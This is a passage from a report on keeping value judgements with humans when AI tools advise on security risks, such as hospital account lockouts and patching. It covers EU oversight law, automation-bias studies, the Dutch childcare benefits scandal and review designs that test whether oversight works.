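"A hundred office workers' accounts look equally suspicious. We can lock all of them until tomorrow morning or leave all of them open. How many would have to be in use by an intruder before you would lock them all?"

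The answer is a threshold, and the formula from the start of this report converts it into how many times worse one error is than the other. Someone who answers "five" is willing to lock out 95 honest people to stop five intruders, so she considers a missed takeover 19 times as bad as a needless lockout.

| Intruders needed, of 100 accounts | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 49 to 1 |
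| 5 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

Because the question compares two actions, people can allow for the work that a lockout interrupts even when there is an intruder.

Because the wording of a question can change the answer, the team should then ask, "How many needless lockouts would you accept to prevent one takeover?" Suppose the security lead, whose first answer gave a threshold of 0.05, now says "eight", which implies a threshold of 1/9, or about 0.11. The team can let her settle the difference by showing her real accounts from last month that fall between the two thresholds. If she would leave open the one at 0.06 but lock the one at 0.08, she would accept between about 12 and 16 needless lockouts to prevent one takeover, which is precise enough to use.

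The group could spend the rest of the hour on the accounts of clinicians who are mid-shift, where its members are most likely to disagree. If the security lead says 10 and the ward manager says 50, each should explain what they imagine going wrong. The ward manager may be thinking of a delayed drug order, while the security lead may not know that clinicians order drugs through these accounts. Any disagreement that remains is about priorities, and the risk owner has to settle it and record why.

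A month later, somebody should ask the same people the first question again without showing them their old answers. If the ward manager's answer has fallen from 50 to 20, the risk owner should find out whether something has changed on the ward or whether the manager was never sure.

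## Whether human review keeps the judgement with humans

The hospital's risk owner can record a ratio and let software apply it to thousands of sign-ins. Most organisations would still want a person to review at least some of the results, and European law requires human oversight of certain AI systems. But a reviewer can approve a recommendation without judging the trade-off behind it.

### What European law requires

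Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

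These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

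Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it. The supplier must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases they review in an hour. Another article of the Act requires that organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't specify how much time they need.

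Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

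A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. European data protection regulators therefore advise that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

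Article 22 remains in force unchanged, but the European Commission has proposed changing it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would abandon the article's present form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own.

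### Whether security decisions fall under these rules

Most security risk decisions fall outside both laws. Article 22 concerns decisions about people, so it rarely applies to patching a computer. Locking an employee's account affects a person, but losing access for an hour is probably too minor for the article to apply, though it might apply to an automatic suspension that lasted weeks.

The AI Act covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. However, a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of systems that are covered and systems that are not, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with employee monitoring.

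| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watches an electricity network for intruders | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns | Yes | It supports functions critical to the grid |
| Locks suspicious accounts, purely to protect company assets | Probably not | The draft guidelines exclude this purpose |
| Profiles employees by how likely they are to break workplace rules | Probably | It evaluates behaviour at work |
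| Ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | The Act lists emergency triage |

The same product can be classified differently depending on its use. The draft guidelines would exclude the tool if the hospital used its sign-in scores only to lock accounts, but would probably include it if managers also used the scores in staff appraisals. Adding a human reviewer would not then exclude it, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. For most decisions about patches and accounts, the rules that matter are those on who may accept a risk, such as NIST's framework and the NIS 2 directive.

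### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias causes two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. An analyst commits the first kind if she follows a model's mistaken recommendation to delay patching an infusion pump. She commits the second if she overlooks a flaw because the model didn't flag it. Reviewing recommendations can catch errors of commission but does little about omissions, because there is no recommendation to review. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's synthesis of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

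Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

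The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The researchers also planted errors in half the cases, whereas a reviewer at work may see an error in one case in a hundred and have even less reason to stay alert. Still, the doctors were free to ignore the model and had been taught to question it, which is roughly the awareness that Article 14 is meant to produce.

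In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens discourage corrections in the same way, since accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means writing a justification.

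In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the others had paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. That explanation fits the Pakistani trial less well, because its participants were doctors making diagnoses, although on paper.

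The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), which studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had taken the calls and could search the family's records, which gave them information to challenge the score that an official who sees only the model's summary of a flaw does not have.

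Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned towards their earlier practice. This was a failure if the judges were ignoring forecasts better than their own, but not if they were rejecting the risk threshold behind the tool's recommendations.

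### How advice can change a reviewer's priorities

Most of these studies used tasks with a right answer, such as the correct diagnosis, so they measured whether reviewers caught factual errors. A reviewer could catch every factual error and still adopt the system's default weighting of the values involved.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen came closer to measuring this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide either on pretrial release for defendants or on government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Green and Chen examined how much weight participants gave to risk in their decisions, separately from how accurately they judged it.

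The estimates changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the bail decisions, participants who saw them reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan decisions, participants became more averse to risk and granted 8.3% less aid. The algorithm gave participants only a probability, with no argument that a defaulted loan was worse than they had supposed or that a family's need for a new roof mattered less.

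Seeing a machine's estimate may shift a person's priorities, which is a problem for the view that machines should estimate and people should set priorities. A manager who sees "takeover risk: 20%" in red may think less about the clinician who can't order drugs, because the screen shows no number for that harm. The experiment found modest effects, and judges or loan officers with settled habits might react differently. Even so, it is a good reason to agree on the ratio before anyone sees the day's cases.

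### Green's and Elish's criticisms of oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for its biases. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial tools, since officials can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then both escape blame for mistakes, because the reviewer was supposed to catch them.

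Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, rather than let machines decide alone. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the tool. A hospital could apply the same test by asking a vendor for results from real reviewers instead of accepting a promise that "a human is always in the loop".

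Defenders of oversight can cite the staff in Allegheny County, who did some of what Green considers unrealistic. But that example supports oversight only at agencies whose reviewers have similar independent information, and Green's proposal would let those agencies proceed once they had shown that their oversight worked.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person who operates or reviews an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts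 emphasised the pilots' serious mistakes, but Elish stresses that years of automation had left crews with little practice at flying by hand.

A security analyst who approves several hundred recommendations in a shift could be in much the same position as the operators in Elish's cases. If one of those recommendations leads to a breach, her name will be beside it in the log. Elish's cases show how blame can shift towards an operator, but not how often it does. Requiring an accountable person to accept each risk could make this worse if the organisation makes that person responsible without giving them control.

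### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to staff for manual review. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

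An official handled every application that the model selected, so the process formally included human review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had a high score. They could ask the parent for more documents, but had no way to tell whether the score reflected a suspicious claim or a foreign passport.

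The officials also had little power over the consequences. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a December 2020 report, a parliamentary committee criticised the administration's all-or-nothing approach, under which parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. The law had no general exception for hardship, and the highest administrative court accepted the strict interpretation until October 2019. An official had no obvious way to act on the judgement that a missing receipt for a few hundred euros did not justify a demand for twenty thousand.

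Some people inside the administration objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, wrote a memo advising that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. She understood the trade-off and had taken time to consider it, but lacked the power to change the outcome.

The committee criticised ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Unlike the pilots in Elish's example, the reviewers did not take most of the public blame. But ministers answered for the system only after years of harm, and a parent could not learn from their resignation why an official had stopped her benefit.

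The model was one of several causes. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used a particular childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however the administration had selected them. The AI Act classes systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 would require that the people overseeing a similar model be able to interpret and override its output. That might have helped an official dismiss an unfounded suspicion, but it would not have let her reduce a disproportionate repayment.

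### Designs that change how people review

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer can reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared this with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people wait for the AI's recommendation or click to ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations more than adding explanations did. People disliked the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction might remove them.

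Deciding first can also make reviewers reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the work take longer.

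This kind of independence is less worrying for a value judgement than for a diagnosis. If the AI detects a fracture that a radiologist missed, she should usually change her mind, but a ward manager has no similar reason to change her cost ratio because a model's recommendation implies a different one. It would therefore be sensible for the manager to commit to the ratio before she sees a recommendation, while remaining free to revise her view of the facts.

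According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Staff can check a trade-off stated in days of exposure and cancelled operations much more easily than a paragraph about why a patch can wait, because they can confirm both numbers.

A system can also leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each option. Thao Le and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards the New XAI* and found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when they received a recommendation, though they ignored the AI slightly more often when it was right. An evidence display can still favour some values over others, because its designer chooses which consequences to list. Showing which option is best under several weightings of the possible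 errors would make the value judgement clearer, but the experiment did not test that.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked people to set the weights for a charity that passes surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, such as how much a recipient's need should count against the distance a volunteer had to drive. The system combined the models' rankings as votes. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process showed that the charity had been making decisions inconsistently.

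Reviewers can feel in control of a system, however, while having little control over it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and this held even when the researchers allowed only very small adjustments. A vendor could therefore please reviewers with a slider that hardly affects the system's decisions. Before trusting such a slider, the hospital should move it from one end to the other and count how many of last month's decisions change.

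### What a reviewer needs to make the value judgement

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and step in for exceptions, and people who set its objectives and review overall results. The hospital can combine these roles so that its official spends her time on cases where values matter.

Suppose she again has two hours to review 300 recommendations to leave flaws unpatched. Her staff run each case with a successful attack counted as 5, 10 and 20 times as bad as the disruption of patching. The recommendation stays the same for 260 flaws, so analysts can check those for factual errors. The recommendations for the other 40 depend on the weighting, so she reviews those herself, with three minutes for each instead of 24 seconds. She sees the consequences of patching and of waiting, makes her choice, and only then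 sees what the model would have done. If a case needs longer, she needs to be able to put it aside and ask the ward.

Human review keeps the judgement with humans only if the reviewer can refuse a recommendation as easily as she can accept it. If she has to write a reason for one, she should have to write a reason for the other. Her refusal must also take effect. If she rejects a recommendation to delay a software patch, for example, the hospital must be able to find the staff and the downtime to install it that night.

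The hospital can test whether this works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "reject" button. To find out whether the official uses it well, the hospital could add ten recommendations with known factual errors to the queue, count how many the official catches, and have staff correct any the official misses before anyone acts on them.

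Planted errors test only a reviewer's grasp of the facts. To test value judgements, the hospital could give the same sign-ins to the security lead and the ward manager, who disagree about how bad a missed account takeover is compared with blocking a legitimate user. When the probability of a takeover is 0.2, they should make opposite decisions. If both approve the tool's recommendation for such a sign-in, at least one is no longer applying the priority she stated.
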